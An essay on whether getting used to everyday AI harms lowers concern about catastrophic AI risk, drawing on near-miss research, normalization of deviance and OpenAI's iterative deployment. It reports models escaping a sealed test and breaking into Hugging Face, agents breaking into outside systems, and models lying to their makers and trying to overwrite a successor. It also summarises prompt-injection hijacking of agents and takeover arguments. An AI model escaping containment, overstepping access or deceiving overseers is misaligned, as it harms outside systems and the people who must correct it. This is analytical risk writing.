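# Getting used to small AI harms and concern about catastrophic risk

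## The question and its background

Most people first used modern artificial intelligence through a chatbot. OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people soon used it and its rivals for homework, letters, computer code and conversation. Some used them to fabricate news, cheat in exams and commit fraud. Schools, banks, election officials and police forces responded mostly with existing methods, and societies have so far coped.

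Over the same four years, AI researchers and the heads of the companies that build these systems have warned of much larger dangers, up to human extinction. Many people have encountered the fraud and the cheating, but nobody has lived through these larger dangers. Does coping with the small harms make people worry less about the large ones, and if so, are they right to worry less?

### Manageable harm and catastrophic risk

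A manageable harm stays limited, people can recover from it, and ordinary means such as policing, product rules or changed habits can reduce it. Voice-cloning fraud is an example. Some banks let customers approve transfers by speaking, and software can now copy a voice. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the problem with Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve. TechFinitive's *Five things Sam Altman said this week* reported that he was terrified that some institutions still accepted a voice print for moving large sums. The ordinary remedy is for banks to replace the voice check with a different one. The harm is manageable for society, though a customer who loses her savings may never get them back.

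Catastrophic risk, or tail risk, is the chance of a rare harm so large that society could not fully recover, with human extinction as the extreme case. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gives the example of very capable models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. A single institution could not fix that by changing its own procedures. He calls for a society-wide defence with countermeasures that would work against any pathogen.

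OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) puts small and catastrophic harms on one scale, from risks that affect a single person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) later reported that Altman would not give up the gains from AI for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but that he thinks the world should refuse the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. The two kinds of harm are not always easy to separate. One hack may set one firm back a week and another may shut hospitals across a country, though the attackers may have used the same tools both times.

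### Habituation and complacency

Habituation is a weaker response to something that people have met repeatedly without serious consequence. A family that moves next to a railway line wakes at every train in the first week and sleeps through them all by the second month. This is reasonable, since the trains do the sleepers no harm. If the children then start crossing the line without looking because no train has come yet, their response has also weakened, but without good reason. This is complacency, which means concern or precaution lower than the evidence warrants.

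The dispute about AI is over whether habituation amounts to complacency. Researchers can measure habituation by asking people the same question every year or by watching what they do. To show complacency, they also need an estimate of the danger, and there is no agreed estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. A poll in which fewer people worried about extinction would not show whether they ought to worry.

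Years without a catastrophe are also weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Four years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 96 percent on the higher estimate and 99.6 percent on the lower. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, this person should move only from 50–50 to roughly 51–49 in favour of the lower estimate. If the danger grows as models improve, safe years with weaker models are even weaker evidence. But if middle-sized disasters usually precede very large ones, a run of years with only small harms is stronger evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. Much of the disagreement is about which of these assumptions fits AI.

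### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment depends on people getting used to AI. The company releases AI in steps of rising capability so that people and institutions can adapt. In 2019 it at first held back GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but he credits the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's account. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his argument that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, and that many safety experts valued the caution given what people knew at the time. The larger debate raises the same issue, since an alarm that looks silly afterwards may still have been reasonable when someone raised it.

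*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. OpenAI reasoned that gradual release gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". The company also wanted to avoid situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right. It said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted.

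The March 2025 statement added a theory of how AI progresses. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case developers learn how to make the next one safe by watching the present one in use. If AGI came as one sudden jump, it would be sensible to treat today's systems with far more caution than their power seems to call for. People who expected a jump saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. The company conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which matters because its whole method assumes that developers can learn something about big steps from small ones.

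The latest formal wording of the policy dates from April 2026. Altman writes that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it, integrate it into ordinary life and decide together how to proceed, and that this "requires time". He adds that OpenAI does not intend this to be its only safety strategy, and he expects periods when the company will have to solve serious problems with governments before it goes further. He treats the policy as part of resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, as opposed to preventing one particular disaster. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) explains resilience using the example of cars, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, licences and crash tests around them.

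The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows the policy applied to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company slowed the release to add safety tests, then gave the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

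Altman has held to the policy even after serious failures. At a New York Times conference in November 2026, he described incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems as lessons, and said that facing reality is the only way the company knows to make the technology safe. This account comes from 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report.

"Time to adapt" can mean two things, which OpenAI's documents do not distinguish. People may use the time to build safeguards comparable to seatbelts and crash tests, or they may just get bored and stop noticing AI. Getting used to AI in this second sense does not put any regulation in place.

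### "Wonders become routine"

Altman described the second kind of adapting in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. The singularity is an old name for a point at which machines improve so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. Altman argued that it had begun and felt surprisingly ordinary. He observed that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." Table stakes, a poker term, are the least a player must put down to join the game.

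People who are calm about AI can cite this as a forecast that has held up. Altman also wrote that people can adapt to almost anything, that society is resilient and learns quickly, and that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". A year later he made the same point with a comparison to electricity, saying that the wonder of light at night "probably wore off pretty fast", while what people did with the light continued to matter.

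People who fear complacency can cite the same sentence as a description of the mechanism that worries them. Altman wrote that the curve of progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If so, past progress feels flat because of where the observer stands, and it would feel flat whether or not the next stretch was dangerous. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi replied that people are "used to" AI in the sense that they have found ways to mostly ignore it, because they are busy. Even fasterplease, who had some sympathy for the gentle thesis, wrote in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that Altman's essay made radical change "feel digestible".

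Altman's quotation does not fully support either side. He was writing about wonders, and his readers extended the point to harms. He also said that solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act on what people really want) should come before making superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) cheap and widely available. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes how little most people see of what is coming. It says that daily life "kept going" once computers could hold a conversation, and describes the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do as immense.

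### Who grows used to AI

At least three groups may grow used to AI, and each sees different things. The public comes across scams, fake pictures and chatbots. Legislators hear from constituents, lobbyists and expert witnesses. AI companies see the results of their own tests, including failures that outsiders learn about late or not at all.

For the public, the difficulty is often salience, which means how much an issue weighs in people's choices, not whether they believe the risk is real. Someone may think that AI could kill everyone and still vote based on rents. In companies, the danger is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Near misses, which are events that could have ended badly but didn't because of luck or good defences, contribute to this when staff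 mistake luck for good defences and relax when they should be more careful. The same event may instead serve as a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action.

The main dates since 2022 show the groups moving at different speeds:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee beside Gary Marcus of New York University and Christina Montgomery of IBM. AI "could go wrong" in many ways, he said at a conference that year, but the benefits outweigh the costs, as the Miami Herald reported.
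- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI, the subject of Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*.
- June 2025: Altman publishes *The Gentle Singularity*.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that two of its models escaped a sealed test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, recount.
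- September 2026: OpenAI releases Astra in stages. Within two weeks Altman backs a call by Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, to slow the pace of improvement. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports his view that the shift towards safety will have a cost and be worth it.
- 30 November 2026: In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei announces on the same day that Anthropic will delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

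The company leaders have sounded more alarmed in public as their models improved. Altman told Axios (2026) in September that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody", fifteen months after he had forecast that the change would feel manageable. Delaying a training run is stronger evidence of alarm than a chief executive's public statements. The public was also restless by then, but partly over other things. Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) describes a rising backlash in August against the industry and its data centres. People can resent a data centre without thinking about engineered pathogens, so anger at AI is a poor guide to concern about catastrophe.

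### Three positions

One position is that coping with manageable harms has led people to see AI as an ordinary regulated product, and so to worry less about catastrophic risk than the evidence warrants. Defenders of the normal technology view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put forward, think this calmer attitude is correct, because AI is a powerful but controllable technology like electricity and governments should treat it as one. Others think that familiar harms make large risks easier to act on, since they give people experience, institutions and a reason to start.

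The answer matters a great deal for policy. OpenAI has argued that if AI is normal technology, society will have a chance to adapt and conventional policy tools should work. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, typical regulation may not achieve much, and governments would have to coordinate far more closely.

The three camps differ in their values less than in their answers to some questions of fact:

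- Has concern about catastrophic risk fallen since 2022, and in which of the three groups? If it has risen, the complacency argument must show that it would have risen further without the small harms.
- Where concern has changed, did experience of manageable harms change it, or did something else, such as news coverage or the warnings of company leaders?
- Do small and large harms share causes and defences? Banks that defeat voice fraud have shown something about resilience, but perhaps nothing about pathogens.
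- Does AI improve smoothly enough for the lessons of one model to hold for the next?
- When an alarming incident does occur, do people take more care afterwards, and for how long?
- Have laws against deepfakes and fraud prepared the way for laws on catastrophic risk, or have they used up the time and attention of the legislators who would have to write them?

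## The case that coping with small harms breeds complacency

On the complacency view, even people who handle fraud or cheating well can become too relaxed about catastrophic risks. A school that moves its exams back to pen and paper has solved a problem and can stop worrying about it. But the experience leaves the head teacher with a general feeling that people cope with AI. When she later hears a warning about engineered pathogens, she feels that this will sort itself out too, even though her exams are no evidence about pathogens.

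Most of the evidence that many people would make this mistake comes from research on hurricanes, spacecraft, nuclear power and the climate, and much of it is older than ChatGPT.

### Near misses

The most directly relevant experiments began with *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), which asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. In the story, as Dillon and Tinsley later described it with Peter Madsen in the Harvard Business Review article *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), the manager is short of time, skips a peer review and leaves a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission goes well. In another, the flaw causes trouble after launch, but the craft can keep sending data because the sun happens to be at the right angle. In the third, the sun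 is at the wrong angle and NASA loses the craft.

The manager made the same decisions whether the mission succeeded, narrowly avoided failure, or ended with the loss of the spacecraft, so a careful judge would rate him about the same in each case. Participants treated the near miss as a success, rating him about as highly as when the mission succeeded and significantly higher than when the spacecraft was lost.

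The researchers then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants controlled an imaginary rover on Mars and learned that a severe storm was almost certain, with a 40 percent chance that driving through it would wreck the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. According to the 2011 article, three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13 percent of those who knew nothing about earlier storms.

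A driver who distrusted the 40 percent figure could reasonably have lowered it, since a rover facing that risk would survive three storms in a row only about 22 percent of the time. But both groups said they knew the risk was 40 percent. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses lower felt risk, the sense of danger that comes from association and memory, without necessarily lowering the probability people would state if asked. If the same is true of AI, opinion polls could miss part of the effect, because someone might keep giving the same odds of an AI catastrophe for years while caring less and less about it.

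Later research looked at households instead of spacecraft. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who had read about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for members of the public and even for people with a special interest in natural disasters.

People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a town can be seen as a disaster that did not occur or as one that almost happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested both interpretations with household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who took the first view underestimated the next danger and took more risks. The second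 view counteracted this and encouraged people to protect themselves. In *Close encounters*, her summary of the research, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient", because people conclude that the system can take the strain, and the second "vulnerable".

Near misses with visible damage ("vulnerable" near misses) make people more cautious than harmless ("resilient") ones do, but it is less clear that they make people more cautious than they were before. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared both kinds with a group that had no information about earlier events. People who read about a harmless near miss took less protective action than this group, and also less than people who read about one with visible damage. The harmless version made people more optimistic in general, which explained part of the difference. Visible damage may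 therefore do little more than prevent the false comfort that a harmless near miss gives.

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes risky choices after near misses to base-rate neglect, which means giving too much weight to the case at hand and too little to how often such things go wrong. On this theory, people who think in concrete detail about a storm that missed them are especially prone to base-rate neglect.

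These findings mostly come from people making choices about imaginary storms and rovers, with nothing at stake. Evidence from real storms is less clear-cut. Dillon recounts a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, only for it to hit North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again.

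At least one AI incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by two of OpenAI's models, can be interpreted both ways. An optimist could call it a resilient near miss, since people discovered the break-in and society carried on. A pessimist could ask what would have happened if more capable models had picked a hospital network. Judging by these experiments, the interpretation that companies and newspapers choose will affect how much care people take next time.

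Voice fraud and exam cheating are different because they did happen, and neither comes close to killing everyone. The experiments show that surviving a storm makes people relax about storms. The complacency view needs something closer to evidence that surviving a small flood makes people relax about earthquakes, which the experiments do not provide.

### Normalization of deviance

Organisations can grow used to danger even when they employ experts whose job is to notice it. Diane Vaughan showed how in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The morning was cold, and hot gas burned through one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets.

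Engineers had known about the problem for years. Nothing in the design allowed for damage to the rings, yet inspectors found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Motherboard reports that managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not redesign the part but filed the damage away as "an acceptable flight risk". Vaughan traced a sequence that repeated itself from flight to flight:

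1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as a burned ring.
2. The organisation formally records that the risk has gone up.
3. Engineers review the evidence and find some margin of safety left.
4. Officials accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back.

At the next inspection, engineers compared the damage with what they had accepted last time, when they should have compared it with the original design. A slightly worse burn therefore looked like a small change from normal. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

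Vaughan found that people had followed the rules carefully at nearly every step, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke them to meet a schedule. This makes her account more worrying, because honest staff and thorough paperwork did not prevent the disaster.

NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003. Investigators blamed a piece of foam that had struck it during launch. According to ScienceBlog, foam had hit the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, and each time luck had prevented a disaster. Madsen's research on NASA suggests that this was avoidable. The agency recorded near misses better, and used them to improve its operations, when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project. Columbia flew in a period when staff reported few near misses.

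The same problem occurs in hospitals. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes how flagrant departures from standards of practice can persist for years. Staff break rules because they come to see them as inefficient or think breaking them will help the patient. Colleagues who notice are afraid to speak up, and managers soften reports of problems before passing them to senior leaders.

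Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, but it is hard to know how often similar warnings lead to nothing. Investigators search the records for warnings after an explosion and nearly always find some, while nobody makes the same search at plants that did not explode. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with American nuclear weapons, raises the same difficulty. It can convince a reader either that the world was very lucky or that the safeguards were better than anyone thought.

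The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in a December 2025 blog post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Companies give AI agents access to email, files and payment systems, although attackers can hijack these agents with instructions hidden in the text they read. On most days no attack occurs, and Rehberger argues that companies mistake this for security. Each month without an attack makes it easier for them to approve more access.

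The same could happen inside the companies that build the models. Suppose testers find that a model lies about its work in one test out of fifty. Engineers retrain it until the rate falls to one in two hundred, managers accept that rate, and the company releases the model without incident. The next model lies in one test out of a hundred and fifty. Someone who compares it with the last release would see a rate close to normal, even though it is a failure by the original aim of a model that does not lie.

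NASA could measure the damage against a written design, but AI companies write their own risk frameworks and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change. Competition explains this clause better than habit does, but if a company lowers a threshold for competitive reasons, its staff may come to see the new one as normal.

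However, the two leading companies have recently become more cautious. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add tests, and Anthropic delayed a training run. In Vaughan's account, NASA also delayed launches, often for technical reasons, yet still came to treat the fault that destroyed Challenger as normal. Better evidence would be a record of which test failures each company accepted for each model, and whether the accepted level rose over time.

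### Familiar things stop being remarkable

People can grow used to unusual weather, with no organisation or close call involved. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich, Flavio Lehner and Patrick Baylis matched more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States with local temperatures, by county and week. People posted more about the weather when their area had an unusually hot or cold week, but the increase shrank if such weeks came back year after year. The researchers estimated that people judge what is normal mainly by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

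The researchers also used the posts to check whether people had adapted to extreme temperatures. Someone who has bought an air conditioner, for example, should mind the heat less. But extreme temperatures kept making the tone of people's posts more negative even after people had stopped commenting on the weather, which the researchers called a "boiling frog" effect.

If concern about AI follows the pattern in the weather data, a few years would be enough to change what people find strange. A chatbot passing a bar exam made headlines in 2023, but by 2026 a newspaper would hardly bother to report it. Altman's remark that wonders become routine fits the weather data well.

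However, people can stop remarking on unusual weather and still worry about the climate. Moore and colleagues studied posts from 2014 to 2016, and in March 2016 Gallup found that American worry about global warming had reached its highest level in eight years. People may have learned about climate change more from scientists and news reports than from their own weather, and they may learn about AI catastrophe in the same indirect way.

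Familiarity may also change how people interpret an accident. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic used the term "signal value" for what an accident suggests about future danger. A train crash can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains and know they sometimes crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have immense social consequences if people see it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but brought the whole American nuclear industry stricter regulation, higher costs and lasting public opposition.

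Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and found that two factors explained most of the pattern in the ratings. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. The other is how unknown the hazard is, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. Accidents alarm people most when the hazard scores high on both.

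On the complacency view, daily use of chatbots and routine fraud move AI from the reactor's side of the map towards the railway's. An AI accident that people in 2022 would have taken as a warning of worse to come would then seem regrettable but ordinary, like a train crash. This inference is plausible, but Slovic did not test it, because he compared different hazards at about the same time rather than following one hazard as people grew used to it. Familiarity also lowers only the second factor, not dread. Many people still dread nuclear power after living with it for seventy years.

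### Limited attention and rare events

Some versions of the view hold that worries compete. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about climate, argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. She drew on work with farmers in the Argentine Pampas, who worried less about politics as their concern about the climate rose, although the political risks had not shrunk. Applied to AI, this suggests that a parent worried about deepfakes of her daughter would have less worry left for human extinction.

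The Covid-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it brought a frightening new danger everywhere at once. If worry is finite, concern about the climate should have dropped in 2020. Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and reported in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021) that respondents' concern about the climate had barely changed. The respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than the virus.

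In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), Matthew Sisco and colleagues separated worry from attention, which the theory treats as one. They found that people who became more worried about Covid did not worry less about the climate, but discussion of climate change declined as the pandemic took over news coverage and social media. People seem able to worry about more things at once than the pool metaphor suggests, while space on front pages and legislative calendars is fixed. The theory is therefore a weak account of how the public feels about AI, but a more promising one of what newspapers print and parliaments debate.

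The claim that small harms crowd out worry about catastrophe is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people get used to those harms. People who have got used to deepfakes and stopped worrying about them should have more worry left for catastrophe, while people whose worry is still taken up by deepfakes have not got used to them. A defender of the complacency view would therefore have trouble applying both claims to the same person at the same time.

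Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, starts from the events that people never meet at all. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) he contrasts rare catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons, the familiar problem in which each herder or fisherman gains by overusing a shared resource and all of them lose. Societies can solve the familiar problem, because they see the fish disappear, learn from this and agree on rules. A rare catastrophe offers no such lessons. Wiener gives three reasons why societies neglect it:

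- People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. With no examples, the danger seems unreal. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic.
- Sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may even decline as the numbers become vast. One trapped child can move people more than a forecast of a billion deaths.
- Courts and penalties cannot deter a disaster that would destroy the courts, or bankrupt the company responsible many times over.

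Most research on risk finds the public more alarmed than the experts, as it was over nuclear power. Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes. He concludes that the best argument for acting early against such risks is that nobody can learn from experience of them, not merely that they are uncertain. He also warns that hasty precautions can create new catastrophic risks.

Wiener's theory does not depend on small harms. It implies that societies would neglect rare catastrophes even if AI had never produced a deepfake. Small harms can still supply the examples people use to imagine an AI disaster, and those examples may mislead them. Someone who remembers a fake video that fooled his uncle may struggle to imagine a pandemic caused by AI. But the video might instead make the danger easier to picture, so the theory is compatible with small harms either lowering or raising concern about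 catastrophe.

### Warning shots from weaker AI

The arguments so far apply to many technologies, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a version specific to AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with current methods will kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they discuss the hope that a smaller disaster will alert people to the danger in time.

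Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that wanted people out of the way would not make a clumsy attempt and leave them time to switch it off. They conclude that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that people will take it as a lesson about weak systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that the model was too stupid to notice, and that the remedy is a smarter one. Both replies would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares most want to stop.

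Yudkowsky and Soares also expect early warnings to lose their effect. They recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. By August 2025 models had done both in tests, and one had tried to overwrite its intended successor. The response was "more or less, a collective shrug". The attempts were rare and happened in contrived laboratory settings, and perhaps the models were only playing a part. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly more competent attempt to seem like old news by the time it happens.

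They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who declared in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, others correctly dismiss it, and afterwards nobody can raise the subject without sounding like that person. The damage here comes from a false alarm, whereas in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments it came from a lucky escape.

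A further argument is that AI developers may be unable to learn from a warning shot even if they take it seriously. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed its three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and fix the design. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers train their models rather than assembling them from known parts. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, but they cannot say exactly what was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad and do not know that mercury is the cause.

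They add two historical cases. Before Covid, some biosecurity experts worried about accidents in laboratories that made viruses more dangerous. The pandemic then killed millions, and although nobody could rule out a laboratory leak as its origin, there was no worldwide ban on such research. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. They infer that a shock helps whoever has a plan ready, so people who fear superintelligence should prepare before one happens.

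The first step is the most open to dispute. It depends on AI systems falling into two groups, one too weak to threaten humanity and one too strong to fail visibly. If capabilities grow gradually, there may be a long period in which models are strong enough to attempt something terrible but clumsy enough to be caught. Such failures would teach people about the right kind of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is hard to tell whether major warning events will come. Their main point is that people need to understand the danger in advance to read a warning correctly, and this holds even if the first step is wrong.

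Events since August 2025 have also gone partly against them. The break-in at Hugging Face was an escape that mattered outside a laboratory, and it made the news. Within months the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slower pace. Anthropic also delayed one training run, which is a real response, though far short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

### Small harms that add up

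All of these arguments concern how experience of manageable harm affects judgement of catastrophic risk, and they assume that the two are separate. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions that assumption. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes decisive risk, in which an AI far beyond human control causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI harms build up and interact until society has lost so much resilience that one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

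Her scenario combines manipulation of what people read and see, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, declining trust, economic disruption and erosion of rights. Each makes the others harder to repair. A country can recover from a cyberattack on its power grid if citizens believe the government's instructions, banks can extend credit and engineers can trust the readings on their screens. The same attack could do far more damage if people no longer believe anything because of fake messages and automation has weakened the economy. Like Moore and colleagues, she compares the process to a frog in slowly heating water.

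Complacency is more dangerous if Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is right, although the hypothesis itself is not about complacency. Someone who judges each harm separately will correctly find that society coped with it, but may not notice that coping became slightly harder each time. For example, banks that stop accepting voice prints have solved the voice-print problem. But if customers also stop believing genuine calls from their bank, part of the harm has shifted to a form that fraud statistics do not measure.

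The hypothesis also weakens the case for treating present harms as a distraction. If small harms can lead to catastrophe, then work on fraud, surveillance and misinformation is also work on catastrophic risk, and public anger about these harms is aimed at the right problems. But every society suffers many harms at once and few collapse, so the hypothesis needs evidence that AI harms reinforce one another faster than institutions repair them. Signs of this would be longer recovery times after similar incidents, or failures that spread further than they once did.

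### Objections from evidence and testability

Most of the evidence for complacency comes from other fields, so its relevance depends on how closely AI resembles them. The resemblance is closest inside AI companies. Like the NASA Vaughan studied, these companies have competitive schedules, only partly understand their technology, and rely on their own staff to judge whether a fault is acceptable. A model that breaks out of its test environment and does little damage is a near miss, as a burned O-ring was at NASA.

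The public's case is much less similar. Homeowners decide whether to buy flood insurance, and the storms they have lived through are the same kind of event as future ones. Few people make any decision that affects the chance of an AI catastrophe, which would be a different kind of event from the fraud they have met. The best AI models also change within months, while hurricanes stay roughly the same for decades, so old experience of AI is more misleading. But startling new abilities may arrive too often for anyone to get used to AI. Direct evidence would have to come from experiments on people who read about AI, which researchers have only recently begun to run.

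The other objection is that the complacency view can seem to explain everything. If concern about catastrophe falls, small harms have lulled people. If it rises, small harms have kept it from rising further. A claim that fits every result has no content, so its defenders need to say in advance what would count against it. Reasonable commitments would be these:

- People who have dealt with AI fraud or cheating and come out unharmed should worry less about catastrophe afterwards than similar people who have had no such experience. If they worry as much or more, the view is wrong about the public.
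- After a failure that did no lasting damage, AI companies should accept similar failures more readily. If they respond with stricter thresholds and longer delays, and keep these up once the headlines have faded, the view is wrong about the companies.
- Legislators who have passed laws on deepfakes and fraud should be slower to take up catastrophic risk than comparable legislators who have not. If the same legislators go on to do both, the view is wrong about them.

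Each of these compares people or organisations with different experience of small harms, without requiring a guess about how worried the whole world would have been had those harms not happened. The comparisons are difficult because the groups may differ in other ways. People who fall for a scam may be unlike those who do not, and a legislator who writes one AI law may be more interested in AI to begin with. Even if all three came out as the view predicts, they would establish habituation but not complacency.

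## The case that AI is a normal technology

Whether people are wrong to get used to AI depends on how dangerous it is. The best-known argument for calm is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on 14 April 2025, two weeks after the release of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself into superintelligence. Readers have since treated the two as rivals.

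### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. In calling AI normal, they describe today's AI as a tool and not something like a new species. They also predict that AI's effects will take decades to arrive and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They say governments and companies should treat AI as something they can and should control.

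In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they decline to attach probabilities to it. Catastrophic risk, though, concerns rare outcomes far from the median. People buy fire insurance even though their houses will probably never burn down. The case for calm therefore depends on the argument that people can stop AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, as well as on a forecast of what will probably happen.

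### From invention to use

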